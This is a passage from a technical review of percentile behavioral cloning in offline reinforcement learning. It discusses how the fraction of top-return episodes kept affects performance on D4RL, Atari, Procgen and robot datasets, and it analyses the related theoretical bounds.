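There is little direct evidence about how %BC performs on D4RL with X below 10%, apart from Bhargava and colleagues' curves and the 2% setting in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' search. More recent work has not added to this evidence, since Omori and colleagues and Younis and colleagues both kept X at 10% for locomotion.

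Two studies of other methods tested smaller fractions. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a penalty to a return-conditioned policy. When the user requests a return higher than any in the data, the penalty keeps the policy close to the actions recorded in trajectories above a chosen return percentile. Using only the top 5% or 1% of trajectories (the 95th or 99th percentile) worked well on all three types of D4RL data tested. Using the top half or all of them performed badly on medium-replay and made less difference on medium and medium-expert.

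This matches the pattern in the %BC sweeps and suggests that the top 1% of a D4RL dataset can still be useful for imitation. However, the policy in that study also trained on the remaining trajectories, whereas a %BC policy would train on only the top 1%.

The other study, *Model-Based Offline Planning* (2020), tried filters from the top 1% to the full dataset on two simulated walking robots. Its method clones the filtered data and also plans ahead with a learned model of the environment. With 500,000 data points from a four-legged robot, the top 10% of episodes gave an average score of 995 with a standard deviation of 1, and the top 80% gave 986 with a standard deviation of 50. The stricter filter barely changed the average but made the results much steadier. Planning can make up for some bad cloning, so pure %BC would probably be more sensitive to the fraction kept.

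### Sweeps on other tasks

Outside D4RL, smaller fractions often do no better than the full dataset. On Atari, plain BC beat every filtered version in all four games that Chen and colleagues tried.

*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) reports a sweep on a physical robot arm. In the pick-and-place task, BC scored 0.723 with the top 50% of trajectories, 0.789 with the top 70%, 0.789 with the top 90% and 0.818 with all of them. In three easier tasks, keeping the top 90% also scored slightly lower than keeping everything. None of these gaps exceeds the reported spreads, which are around 0.2 for pick-and-place. Most of the data was already good, so the filter had few failures to remove. In the easier tasks, 90% of trajectories completed the task with a high score.

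In 2024, Light and colleagues tested the same four fractions as Chen and colleagues on three Procgen games, which have randomly generated levels. A trained expert played 100 episodes of each game to produce the data. The scores below are for levels that also appear in the data.

| Game | 10%BC | 25%BC | 40%BC | 100%BC | Share of steps that 40%BC keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 70% |
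| Starpilot | 1.73 | 2.10 | 2.17 | 1.85 | 61% |
| Jumper | 1.79 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 2.32 | 28% |

A fraction of 40% scored highest on two games in the table, but this is weak support for a moderate percentile because the best fraction on new levels was 10% for Bigfish, 40% for Starpilot and 100% for Jumper. The reported spreads on the levels in the table range from 1.4 to 4.1, much more than the gaps between fractions. These spreads measure variation between episodes, so the averages over ten trained policies are more precise than the spreads suggest. A bigger problem is that none of the policies learned to play well. The best cloned policies scored less than a tenth of the expert's 14.3 on Bigfish and 28.9 on Starpilot.

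The dataset sizes suggest that Light and colleagues counted episodes, which would explain why 40%BC kept anywhere from 28% to 70% of the steps.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of offline learning in the strategy game StarCraft II, found that cloning only a smaller set of higher-quality episodes gave worse results than cloning all of them. Training on all the episodes and then continuing on the high-quality ones worked best. None of the D4RL sweeps above includes this two-stage approach, because they either use an episode from the start of training or never use it.

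A moderate filter did best in a sweep on language models in *Filter, Then Reweight* (2026). A student model learns from a teacher model's evaluation of its answers, and the filter discards the answers to which the teacher assigns the lowest probability. Average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks was 58.5% when the filter discarded the lowest-ranked 10% of answers, 60.8% at 20%, 58.8% at 30% and 58.1% at 40%, so the best kept fraction was 80%. But the filter ranked answers by the teacher's probabilities instead of returns, and the sweep tested no kept fraction below 60%, so it has little bearing on whether keeping 10% or 25% is better on D4RL.

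The effect of the kept fraction can also depend on the ranking, and a good ranking matters more when the fraction is small. *DataMIL* (2025) selects data from earlier robot tasks to help train a policy for a new one, using an estimate of how much each piece of data will help. On five simulated tasks, it did much better than two simpler selection methods when each could keep only 5% or 10% of the earlier data. From 20% upwards, all three performed about equally well because each had included most of the useful data.

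## Why the best fraction can lie between the extremes

A stricter filter gives the clone better behavior to copy but fewer examples of it, so the best fraction to keep can lie anywhere between a single episode and the whole dataset. This trade-off is easiest to derive for a deterministic environment, where the same actions from the same start always earn the same return.

### The policy that the filter aims at

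With unlimited data, %BC learns how often each action occurs in each state among the kept episodes. In 2022, Brandfonbrener and colleagues wrote this target policy as

π_ρ(a|s) = β(a|s) · P(g ≥ g_ρ | s, a) / P(g ≥ g_ρ | s)

- β(a|s) is the probability that the behavior policy takes action a in state s, which is what plain BC would learn.
- P(g ≥ g_ρ | s, a) is the share of episodes with action a in state s that pass the filter. Here g is the return of the whole episode, and g_ρ is the threshold that a fraction ρ of all episodes reach.
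- P(g ≥ g_ρ | s) is the same share for all episodes that visit s, whatever the action. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

By Bayes' rule, the filter makes an action more likely if episodes with that action pass more often than other episodes through the same state. Suppose every episode starts in one state, where the behavior policy goes left 80% of the time and right 20%. If 5% of the left episodes and 30% of the right ones pass, the filter keeps 10% of the data, and the target policy goes right 60% of the time. At a higher threshold, where only 0.5% of the left episodes and 10% of the right ones pass, the filter keeps 2.4% of the data, and the target policy goes right 83% of the time.

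Raising the threshold removes the worst of the remaining episodes, so the mean return of the kept episodes can't fall. It is less obvious that a clone would earn that mean, because it sees only the current state and may mix pieces of different episodes. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that for practically any policy, even one that acts on the whole history, there is a policy that looks only at the current state and visits each state-action pair as often on average, so it has the same expected return. This policy takes each action in proportion to how often the action occurs in that state, which is what cloning learns. If the starting state is fixed and the environment has no randomness, π_ρ therefore earns the mean return of the kept episodes. In a random environment this result no longer holds, because kept episodes may owe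 part of their return to luck, which no policy can reproduce.

Only the averages have to match. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a policy that repeats one action n times and then stops. A clone that doesn't track how many times it has acted has to stop at random, so its episodes vary in length around a mean of n. The result also requires a clone that reproduces the mix of actions. A network trained with the squared-error loss given earlier learns the average action. If half the kept episodes pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action leads into the obstacle.

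A higher target can still be far from the best possible policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic problem in which the first action leads to a good or a bad branch. On the good branch, the right action gives a reward of 1 per step, but the behavior policy takes it only 10% of the time. On the bad branch, the right action gives 0.5, and the behavior policy takes it half the time. A return of 2 requires two right actions on the good branch (a probability of 1%) or four on the bad one (6.25%). If the data splits evenly between the branches, a filter with a threshold of 2 keeps about six bad-branch episodes for every good-branch episode.

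The filter reliably selects the good branch only when the threshold is above the highest return possible on the bad branch. With 20 steps per episode, fewer than one episode in 10 billion has a return that high. With a dataset of realistic size, percentile behavioral cloning will therefore not find the best policy here, whatever fraction of the data it keeps.

### What the theory guarantees

In an appendix, Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound how much return %BC can lose. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of H steps, and they write J(π) for the expected return of policy π. They measure the environment's randomness by ε, the largest probability that a step's reward or next state differs from its usual outcome.

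Theorem 3 concerns the target policy:

g_ρ − J(π_ρ) ≤ ε · (1/α_ρ + 2) · H²

When transitions and rewards are deterministic, ε is 0 and the target policy earns at least the threshold return g_ρ. This is weaker than a guarantee of the kept episodes' mean return, but it also holds when starting states are random. The proof lets the policy depend on the rewards collected so far, which an ordinary %BC network doesn't see.

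The paper defines the coverage α_ρ in two ways. In the main text, an episode from any state must pass the filter with probability at least α_ρ. In the printed theorem, each starting state must instead account for at least a fraction α_ρ of the kept episodes. The proof relies on the main text's condition, applied to starting states, and the theorem can fail under the condition printed in it.

For example, suppose a one-step problem has a single action that pays 1 in one case out of 100 and 0 otherwise, and the filter keeps only the episodes that paid 1. The threshold is 1 and the policy earns 0.01 on average, so the gap is 0.99. With only one starting state, the printed condition gives α_ρ = 1 and a bound of 0.03, which is smaller than the gap. The main text's condition gives α_ρ = 0.01 and a bound of 1.02, which holds.

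Theorem 4 concerns the gap between the target and the policy π̂ that training actually produces:

J(π_ρ) − J(π̂) ≤ C_ρ · H² · √(2 L_ρ(π̂))

L_ρ is the expected training loss, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities of π_ρ and π̂, averaged over the states in the kept episodes. C_ρ limits the mismatch in states by requiring that π_ρ visit no state more than C_ρ times as often as the kept episodes do. The result of Laroche and colleagues implies that C_ρ can be 1 in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state.

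Corollary 5 replaces the loss with the amount of data:

J(π_ρ) − J(π̂) ≤ O( C_ρ H² · ( √c · (log(|Π|/δ) / ((1−ρ)N))^(1/4) + √ε_approx ) + (ε/α_ρ) · H² )

The O means "up to a constant factor". N is the size of the dataset, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The constant c limits how much the policies' log-probabilities can vary, and ε_approx bounds the loss of the best available policy.

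The term (1−ρ)N is almost certainly a misprint for ρN. In the main text, %BC uses ρN samples. With the formula as printed, the sample count for a filter that keeps 2% of the data would be 98% of the data, and the bound for plain BC would be infinite.

A smaller ρ raises the threshold g_ρ in Theorem 3, but it also raises the possible cloning loss in Corollary 5, which scales as (ρN)^(−1/4). Cutting the data to a tenth multiplies that part of the bound by about 1.8.

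These upper bounds limit how bad the result can be but don't predict it, so the fraction with the best guarantee may not give the best score. The bounds are also very loose for long episodes. No policy can lose more than H, the highest possible return, so a bound above H is uninformative. Even with C_ρ = 1, the bound in Theorem 4 is below H only if the loss L_ρ is smaller than 1/(2H²), which is 0.0000005 for the 1,000-step episodes of D4RL locomotion.

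Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved faster rates for cloning in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. With n demonstrated episodes, the lost return shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, when the demonstrator chooses its actions partly at random, and at least as fast as 1/n when it is deterministic. They also constructed problems in which no imitation method improves on these rates. For a deterministic demonstrator, the bound is 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n, where R is the range of possible returns. It becomes informative once n exceeds 8 · log(2|Π|/δ), regardless of episode length.

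These rates assume that one policy produced all the demonstrations and that the learner can represent it exactly. Filtered episodes often come from several policies, and the filter selects them by outcome, so the rates are only a rough guide for %BC.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from any dataset. Suppose the returns of N episodes are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The top fraction ρ then has a mean return of 100 − 50ρ. Suppose also that cloning n episodes loses 100/√n points, in line with the slower rate of Foster and colleagues. The score is then

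score = 100 − 50ρ − 100/√(ρN)

For N = 1,000:

| Kept fraction | Episodes kept | Mean return of kept episodes | Cloning loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 99.0 | 22.4 | 76.6 |
| 5% | 50 | 97.5 | 14.1 | 83.4 |
| 10% | 100 | 95.0 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| 20% | 200 | 90.0 | 7.1 | 82.9 |
| 40% | 400 | 80.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 50.0 | 3.2 | 46.8 |

The best fraction is 10%, but the peak is flat. Any fraction between 6% and 16% scores within one point of the best, and going from 10% to 25% lowers the score by 3.8 points. That drop is smaller than the noise threshold estimated above for five of the six D4RL datasets in Chen and colleagues' sweep, so a real peak of this shape would be hard to detect with three seeds.

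To find the best fraction for any N, set the derivative of the score with respect to ρ to zero:

−50 + 50 · N^(−1/2) · ρ^(−3/2) = 0, so ρ = N^(−1/3)

The number of episodes kept is ρN = N^(2/3), which rises with N even though the fraction falls. With eight times as much data, the best fraction halves and the number of kept episodes quadruples.

| Episodes in dataset | Best fraction | Episodes kept | Score at best fraction | Score at 10% | Score at 100% |
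|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.5% | 22 | 67.7 | 63.4 | 40.0 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 46.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 464 | 93.0 | 91.8 | 49.0 |
| 100,000 | 2.2% | 2,154 | 96.8 | 94.0 | 49.7 |

More data improves plain BC very little here, because the average episode is mediocre and cloning it more accurately doesn't make it better. With filtering, more data means we can keep a smaller fraction of the episodes and still have enough to train on. Keeping a fixed 10% stays within 5 points of the best score even as the dataset grows a thousandfold.

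The best fraction also depends on how fast the cloning loss shrinks, which is rarely known in practice. The next table keeps the constants 50 and 100 and changes only the rate:

| Cloning loss for n episodes | Best fraction at N = 1,000 | Best fraction falls as | Episodes kept rise as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/n^(1/4), the rate in Corollary 5 | 14.4% | N^(−1/5) | N^(4/5) |
| 100/n^(1/2) | 10% | N^(−1/3) | N^(2/3) |
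| 100/n, the rate for a deterministic demonstrator | 4.5% | N^(−1/2) | N^(1/2) |

Under all three rates, the best fraction falls and the number of kept episodes rises as N grows. This prediction is more reliable than any specific percentage for the best fraction.

The best fraction also depends on how hard the task is to clone and how much the returns vary. If returns are spread evenly over w points and cloning n episodes loses K/√n points, the best fraction is (K/w)^(2/3) · N^(−1/3), where N is the total number of episodes. With 1,000 episodes and w = 100, doubling K from 100 to 200 raises the best fraction from 10% to 16%. If K stays at 100 but returns are spread over only 10 points, the best fraction is 46%, because strict filtering gains little when returns are similar. With only 100 such episodes, it is 100%, which is plain BC.

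### Narrower coverage of states

In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, a perfect copy of the best episode would be enough. Real clones make small errors, and each error can lead to a state slightly different from any in the data. The clone has no example to follow there, so it makes a larger error and drifts further away. A strict filter makes this drift worse because the best episodes tend to resemble each other. The top Hopper runs, for example, may contain few stumbles and recoveries, so a clone trained on them has few examples of how to recover.

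*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) bounds how far the states a clone visits can drift from the demonstrator's. The drift depends on the clone's errors in the states it reaches, but training reduces errors only in the recorded states. Errors early in an episode matter most because they affect every later step.

They also estimated how likely the data is to cover the next state when random noise scatters that state. If a single recorded example has probability p of lying close enough, N examples cover the state with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1%, this probability is almost 100% with 1,000 examples, 63% with 100, and 18% with 20. The formula overstates coverage somewhat, because unusual states are harder to cover than typical ones.

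A p of 1% is not especially low. A Walker2d state consists of 17 numbers, and if each one independently has a 76% chance of being close enough, the chance that all 17 are close enough is only about 1%.

Researchers disagree about how badly errors build up. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, as in D4RL, errors can grow exponentially with episode length even in seemingly benign systems. It also shows that plain cloning avoids this when the demonstrations are spread out enough. However, Foster and colleagues cloned a trained Walker2d policy with episodes of different lengths and found that the share of reward lost did not grow with length. Their setup was about as favorable to cloning as possible, because the demonstrator was a single consistent policy and the clone had the same network design.

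Low-return episodes can supply the missing variety. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) tested clones of expert policies on simulated control tasks. Training on both clean expert runs and runs with added noise helped, though the difference was small when data was plentiful. If the noise lowers the return, a strict return filter would discard the runs that helped.

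Variety alone isn't enough. Belkhale and colleagues added noise to the training data for two simulated tasks, moving a point around an obstacle and fitting a nut onto a peg. Adding more noise to the environment while keeping the demonstrator's actions correct generally improved success until the data became too sparse. Noise in the demonstrator's actions did much more harm, especially in small datasets, because a few noisy examples don't reveal the right action.

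Their measurements of human demonstrations are consistent with this. On the nut task, 100 demonstrations from the worse operators covered more varied states than 100 from the better ones. But policies cloned from the worse operators succeeded only 2% of the time, compared with 36% for those cloned from the better operators. Keeping a larger fraction of the data helps only if the added episodes also contain reasonable actions in the new states.

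Results from *AlphaStar Unplugged* hint that filtering can hurt performance by reducing the variety of the data, apart from reducing the amount. Cloning with only 10% of the StarCraft II episodes gave a win rate close to the best, but cloning with a high-quality subset did worse than cloning with the full dataset. Unless that subset held far less than 10% of the data, its reduced variety is a more likely cause than its size.

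Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bounds have no separate term for this effect. Their C_ρ compares the kept data with the states that the ideal target policy visits, and the actual clone's drift enters only through the factor H². The worked example also leaves the effect out. If a strict filter narrows coverage, the cloning loss at small ρ is larger than 100/√(ρN), and the best fraction is higher than in the example.

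### Useful actions in low-return episodes

The formula for π_ρ shows when discarding the good actions in failed episodes is wasteful. If every action in a state gives the episode the same chance of passing the filter, the ratio in the formula is 1 and the target policy in that state is β. Filtering then removes valid examples from that state without improving the target policy. A return filter is most wasteful when a few critical decisions determine the outcome and the behavior policy acts sensibly everywhere else.

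This problem now comes up in training language-model agents, where it is common to clone only successful attempts at a task. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, warns that this can remove the examples agents need to learn to diagnose problems and adapt, such as by repairing a failed installation. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) therefore keeps some unsuccessful attempts if the agent responded sensibly to feedback, and rejects successes that relied on leaked answers.

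Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, measured how useful failed attempts are for training. They trained a language model on another agent's attempts to fix software bugs, 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed. A second language model judged each step of the failed attempts. For the steps it marked as harmful, they set w to 0 in the weighted loss given earlier, instead of doing so for whole episodes.

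| Training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 7.0% |
| Failed attempts only | 28.5% |
| All attempts | 28.5% |
| Successful attempts only | 30.9% |
| All attempts, without the harmful steps of the failures | 32.2% |

Training on failures alone achieved about nine tenths of the improvement from training on successes. The judge marked only 7.1% of the steps in failed attempts as harmful, compared with 4.1% in successful ones. The true shares are probably higher, since the judge found 28% of the harmful steps in a hand-labeled sample.

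Filtering out whole failures still beat keeping them unedited, by 2.4 points. Removing only their harmful steps added another 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. The interval understates the uncertainty, because Slinko and colleagues found that two training runs with different seeds differ by 1.1 points on average. In a separate test on failed attempts alone, with five training runs, removing the harmful steps also improved results, by 1.1 points.

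## Adjusting the fraction to the make-up and size of the dataset

Keeping the top 10% more than doubles the score of behavioral cloning on one type of D4RL data, makes almost no difference on another and lowers the score on a third. In 2021, Emmons and colleagues ran plain and filtered BC on all of these types with the same code:

| Data | Plain BC | Filtered BC |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random | 2.9 | 2.6 |
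| Locomotion, medium | 56.9 | 58.1 |
| Locomotion, medium-replay | 26.9 | 59.7 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | 71.7 | 104.3 |
| AntMaze | 16.7 | 41.4 |
| Kitchen | 51.5 | 36.7 |

In AntMaze, the filter kept the successful trajectories instead of the top 10%. The best fraction depends mostly on whether the high-return episodes show better behavior than the rest and whether enough of them remain to train on.

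### Data from a single policy

Each medium dataset comes from a single policy, and its returns usually have a single peak. The clearest example is HalfCheetah medium, where even the best episode's return is barely above average and the score hardly changes with X.

The best episode in Hopper medium has more than twice the average return and a normalized score of about 100, but the clone of the top 10% scored only 4.0 points more than plain BC. Because a single policy produced all the data, the longest runs probably came more from good starting states and random variation in its actions than from a better way of hopping. A network that learns the average action does not reproduce that variation. Plain BC is therefore a sensible default for data from a single policy, even if the returns vary a lot.

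Random data is usually worse still. Plain and filtered BC both score below 5 on all three bodies. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that a fully random policy tries many actions, but only in the states it can reach. A random Hopper policy falls almost at once, so even its best episodes contain no examples of steady hopping.

Filtering random data can still work if some of the random runs solve the task. In Key-to-Door, about 3% of random episodes succeed. Chen and colleagues cloned only those in 2021:

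| Random episodes | Successes among them (approx.) | Plain BC | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 | 1.4% | 69.9% |
| 10,000 | 310 | 1.6% | 95.1% |

A 10% cut would have been too loose here, because it would have kept about 100 of the 1,000 episodes, 69 of them failures. Both rows of the table have the same mix of good and bad episodes, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. Ten times as much data barely helped plain BC but raised the success rate of filtered BC by 25 points.

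### Mixtures of good and bad policies

Suppose a share p of the episodes comes from a good policy with mean return E, and the rest from a worse policy with mean return M. If every good episode outranks every bad one, the mean return of the kept episodes is

- about E, if X is at most p
- M + (E − M) · p/X, if X is larger than p.

In HalfCheetah medium-expert, half the episodes come from the expert policy and half from the medium policy, with mean normalized scores of about 88 and 41. The kept episodes average at least 88 for any X up to 50%, then 80 at X = 60%, 72 at 75% and 64 at 100%. The trained policy's score should therefore plateau from the smallest fraction with enough data up to p, which is 50% here.

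Real scores can fall faster beyond the plateau than this formula suggests. The four plain BC scores given earlier for this dataset range from 43.0 to 59.9, all below the data's average of 64. When two policies act differently in similar states, the clone may learn a compromise that works worse than either.

Unfiltered BC gives unpredictable results on Walker2d medium-expert. Emmons and colleagues scored 107.5 with it, while two other groups scored below 40. Another experiment by Emmons and colleagues on the same dataset suggests why. They gave their return-conditioned policy, RvS-R, many different target returns, but its scores always fell near one of two levels. A target of 100 produced about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The data seems to contain two separate behaviors with nothing in between, so small differences in training may determine which one an unfiltered clone follows.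 Filtering removes the weaker behavior and with it most of this uncertainty.

A histogram of episode returns in such a dataset has two humps, and any threshold in the gap between them separates the policies. X should be at most the share of episodes above the gap. A much smaller X discards good episodes for little gain, and losing those episodes is harmless in a dataset of two million steps but not in a small one.

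Random episodes are the easiest contamination to remove, since they normally rank at the bottom. In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues added an equal amount of data from a random policy to several datasets. BC's performance fell more than that of Decision Transformer and CQL, and on HalfCheetah BC sometimes failed outright. They did not test a filter, but keeping the top half of the episodes should have removed nearly all the added data.

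AntMaze is the extreme case of a mixture, with only two possible returns. Emmons and colleagues' scores there, which are percentages of successful runs, show how the gain depends on the share of successes:

| Dataset | Successful trajectories | Plain BC | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 52% | 54.6 | 60.0 |
| medium-play | 20% | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| medium-diverse | 12.5% | 0.0 | 37.2 |

Removing the failed trajectories added 5 points when they made up about half of the dataset. When they made up 80%, plain BC never reached the goal. Many of the failed trajectories lead to other destinations, so the data probably contains conflicting directions at the same junctions. Plain BC also scored 0 in both large mazes, while filtered BC scored 28.0 on the play data and 34.3 on the diverse data.

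Even when trained only on successful trajectories, the cloned policies fail at least 40% of the time. A stricter filter can't help, because all the remaining trajectories have the same return.

### Replay buffers

The returns in a replay buffer often have a long tail, with many early failures and a few late successes. *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists data like this, which has some high-return trajectories but a much lower average return, as one of two promising settings for offline RL. The other is data with a lot of exploration.

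Unlike a two-policy mixture, a dataset with a long tail of returns has no natural gap at which to set the threshold. Each tightening of the filter removes episodes somewhat worse than those it keeps, until too few are left to train on.

The mean return alone limits how much data can be kept before the selection includes low-return trajectories. If returns are never negative, the share of trajectories with a return of at least b can't exceed the mean divided by b (Markov's inequality). Hopper medium-replay has a mean return of 467 and a best return of 3,193. The lowest return in its top 25% of trajectories is therefore at most 1,868, and the lowest in its top 40% is at most 1,168, just over a third of the best. Hopper returns can be slightly negative, but too rarely to matter here.

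This roughly fits the steep decline between 10% and 40% in Chen and colleagues' sweep on that dataset. The fit isn't closer because they counted timesteps, which makes their cuts stricter than those in the calculation.

HalfCheetah medium-replay is also a replay buffer, but its average return is 62% of its best, compared with 15% for Hopper, so much of its data must be fairly close to the agent's final level. In the same sweep, keeping 10%, 25% or 40% of the data gave almost the same score. A strict cut is therefore justified for a replay buffer only if its return distribution has a thin upper tail.

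### When 10% is too little data

The Kitchen results show both what a filter can gain and what it can destroy:

| Dataset | Steps | A tenth of the steps | Episodes that solve the whole task | Plain BC | 10%BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3,680 | 368 | all | 65.0 | 4.0 |
| Partial | 136,950 | 13,695 | some | 38.0 | 66.0 |
| Mixed | 136,950 | 13,695 | none | 51.5 | 40.0 |

Each subtask is worth 25 points, so filtering reduced the average on the complete data from 2.6 subtasks to less than 0.2. If a demonstration takes about 200 steps, this dataset has fewer than 20 demonstrations, and keeping the top 10% leaves one or two. Filtering also doesn't select better behavior, because every demonstration already completes all four subtasks. Their returns probably tie, which would make the choice among them arbitrary.

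Partial and mixed have the same number of steps, so keeping the top 10% leaves about 70 demonstrations in each under the same assumption. Size therefore can't explain why filtering raised the score on partial by 28 points and lowered it on mixed by 11.5. In partial, the top-ranked demonstrations include some of the whole task, and cloning the top 10% scored 66.0, about the same as cloning complete without filtering. In mixed, even the best demonstrations miss part of the task. The filter may have kept many that miss the same part and discarded those that show it. Emmons and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, so the drop on mixed is less certain than the collapse on complete.

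For a dataset like mixed, filtering by return works poorly at any X, because the missing skill may appear only in lower-return episodes. Checking which subtasks the kept episodes contain would reveal this problem before training.

The other well-known failure is on Atari, where Chen and colleagues ran their four fractions in 2021. A score of 100 is that of a professional gamer, and the figures after ± are the spread across three seeds:

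| Game | 10%BC | 25%BC | 40%BC | 100%BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 28.5 ± 8.2 | 73.5 ± 6.4 | 108.2 ± 67.5 | 138.9 ± 61.7 |
| Qbert | 6.6 ± 1.7 | 16.0 ± 13.8 | 11.8 ± 5.8 | 17.3 ± 14.7 |
| Pong | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 13.3 ± 2.7 | 72.7 ± 13.3 | 85.2 ± 20.0 |
| Seaquest | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 1.6 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |

Plain BC leads 10%BC by at least three standard errors in every game except Qbert, but its lead over 40%BC is less than two standard errors in every game. The results therefore show that keeping 10% of the data is too strict, but they don't show that filtering always hurts.

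These results are surprising if one looks only at the make-up of the data. The Atari data comes from an agent's replay buffer, as does the medium-replay data, where a strict cut worked best. At 500,000 steps, the Atari dataset is also larger than any medium-replay dataset in D4RL, and a 10% cut still leaves 50,000 steps.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness of %BC on Atari to the small amount of data. This is plausible because an Atari policy learns from images and must first learn which pixels matter, whereas a Hopper state is a list of 11 numbers. Bhargava and colleagues later found that Decision Transformer's average score on the same four games kept rising until the dataset reached about 1.5 million steps. Chen and colleagues' BC used the same network, so 500,000 steps were probably too few for it even without a filter. They also trained on the smaller subsets for fewer gradient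 steps, which may explain some of the gap.

The D4RL locomotion datasets are at the other end of the scale. *Offline Behavioral Data Selection* (2025) relabeled them with near-expert actions and found that a random 1–5% of the steps gave 90% of the full dataset's score. Scores leveled off at about 10,000 steps of data. Even the top 10% of HalfCheetah medium-replay, one of the smallest of these datasets, has 20,000 steps, which helps explain why a 10% cut lowers scores so little on D4RL. Filtered data with its original actions is harder to learn from, though, because those actions are less consistent and the steps come from fewer episodes.

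Ranking single steps instead of episodes can work worse than choosing steps at random. In the same study, with a budget of 1,024 steps, randomly chosen steps gave an average normalized score of 33.5 over nine datasets, while the steps with the highest rewards gave only 5.0. Lei and colleagues suggest that the cause is a lack of diversity. High rewards go to a body already running at full speed, so the highest-reward steps probably include few examples of how to start or recover. Percentile behavioral cloning reduces this problem by keeping whole episodes, including their starts.

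A useful control is to train on a random 10% of the episodes as well as on the best 10%. The drop in performance from the full dataset to the random subset measures the loss from having less data, and the difference between the two subsets measures the benefit of better data. Chen and colleagues' sweeps lack this control, so it is unclear how much of the performance loss on Atari comes from the smaller dataset and how much from the loss of variety.

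### When most of the data is already good

The physical robot arm described earlier is an example of data with few failures. For *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022), a hand-written program performed four tasks, and the researchers ranked each run by the highest reward it reached. These are the scores with and without the lowest-ranked 10%:

| Task | Average score in the data | BC, all runs | BC, top 90% |
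|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.960 | 0.924 | 0.899 |
| Slide | 0.819 | 0.681 | 0.659 |
| Lift | 0.948 | 0.823 | 0.784 |
| Pick and place | 0.875 | 0.818 | 0.789 |

The policies trained on filtered data had 12 test runs each, and those trained on the full data had 36. The gaps in the table range from 0.4 to 1.9 standard errors, so none is convincing by itself. But they are all in the same direction, as are the results of the stricter cuts on pick and place.

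Those stricter cuts are informative because the program failed more often on this task. The top 70% contains 426 of the 616 runs and has a threshold of 0.792, just below the 0.8 that counts as completing the task. It therefore keeps all the successful runs and few failed ones, but it still brought no improvement. The top 50% has a threshold of 0.935, higher than the 0.924 that a human operator scored, so it discards many successful runs. Training on it gave the lowest score, though only 1.4 standard errors below that of the full dataset.

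In all four tasks, the clone did worse than the average run it had copied. The main weakness was therefore in the cloning, and a filter that removes examples to raise the data's average quality slightly doesn't address it. But a clone that does worse than its data is not always a reason to keep more data. In AntMaze, the cause was conflicting behavior in the data, and filtering fixed it. The random-subset control can distinguish these cases.

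Human demonstrations in Robomimic allow a finer comparison. The better, okay and worse operators each contributed 100 demonstrations per task, and Bhargava and colleagues trained BC on different combinations, with these success rates:

| Training data | Share of all demonstrations | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 33% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Better and okay | 67% | 99.3% | 90.7% | 56.7% |
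| Better and worse | 67% | 100% | 76.0% | 46.7% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 86.0% | 52.7% |
| Okay | 33% | 96.0% | 72.0% | 27.3% |
| Worse | 33% | 100% | 56.7% | 22.0% |

Lift is so easy that the choice of data hardly matters. In Can, adding data from the okay operators to data from the better ones raised success by 7.4 points, about five standard errors. In Square, where the arm fits a square nut onto a peg, the same addition made no clear difference. Adding data from the worse operators instead lowered success by 7.3 points in Can and 12.0 in Square.

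The scores for each group alone suggest a reason for the difference. A policy trained only on the okay operators scored 11 points lower than one trained on the better operators in Can, and 31 points lower in Square. Extra demonstrations seem to help when they are nearly as good as the ones already kept, but the benefit disappears as the quality gap widens. In this table, the best fraction for Can is 67%, while the results for 33% and 67% in Square are too close to separate.

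Consistency may matter as well as skill. Robomimic also has 200 demonstrations of each task from a single experienced operator, and BC trained on them succeeded 95.3% of the time in Can and 78.7% in Square. With the same number of demonstrations from the better and okay operators, it succeeded 90.7% of the time in Can and 56.7% in Square.

A return filter could not have made any of these selections because all the returns are the same. When the file records who gave each demonstration, sorting by operator is a better first step.

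### How far a return histogram can guide the choice

Plotting the returns takes minutes and needs no training, but the shape alone can mislead. The following table compares a simple summary of the distribution, the mean return as a share of the best, with the points that Emmons and colleagues gained by keeping the top 10%:

| Dataset | Mean return as a share of the best | Gain from 10%BC |
|---|---|---|
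| Hopper medium-replay | 15% | 57.8 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 17% | 36.5 |
| Hopper medium | 44% | 4.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 56% | 58.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 62% | 4.0 |
| Walker2d medium | 67% | −0.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 69% | 37.7 |
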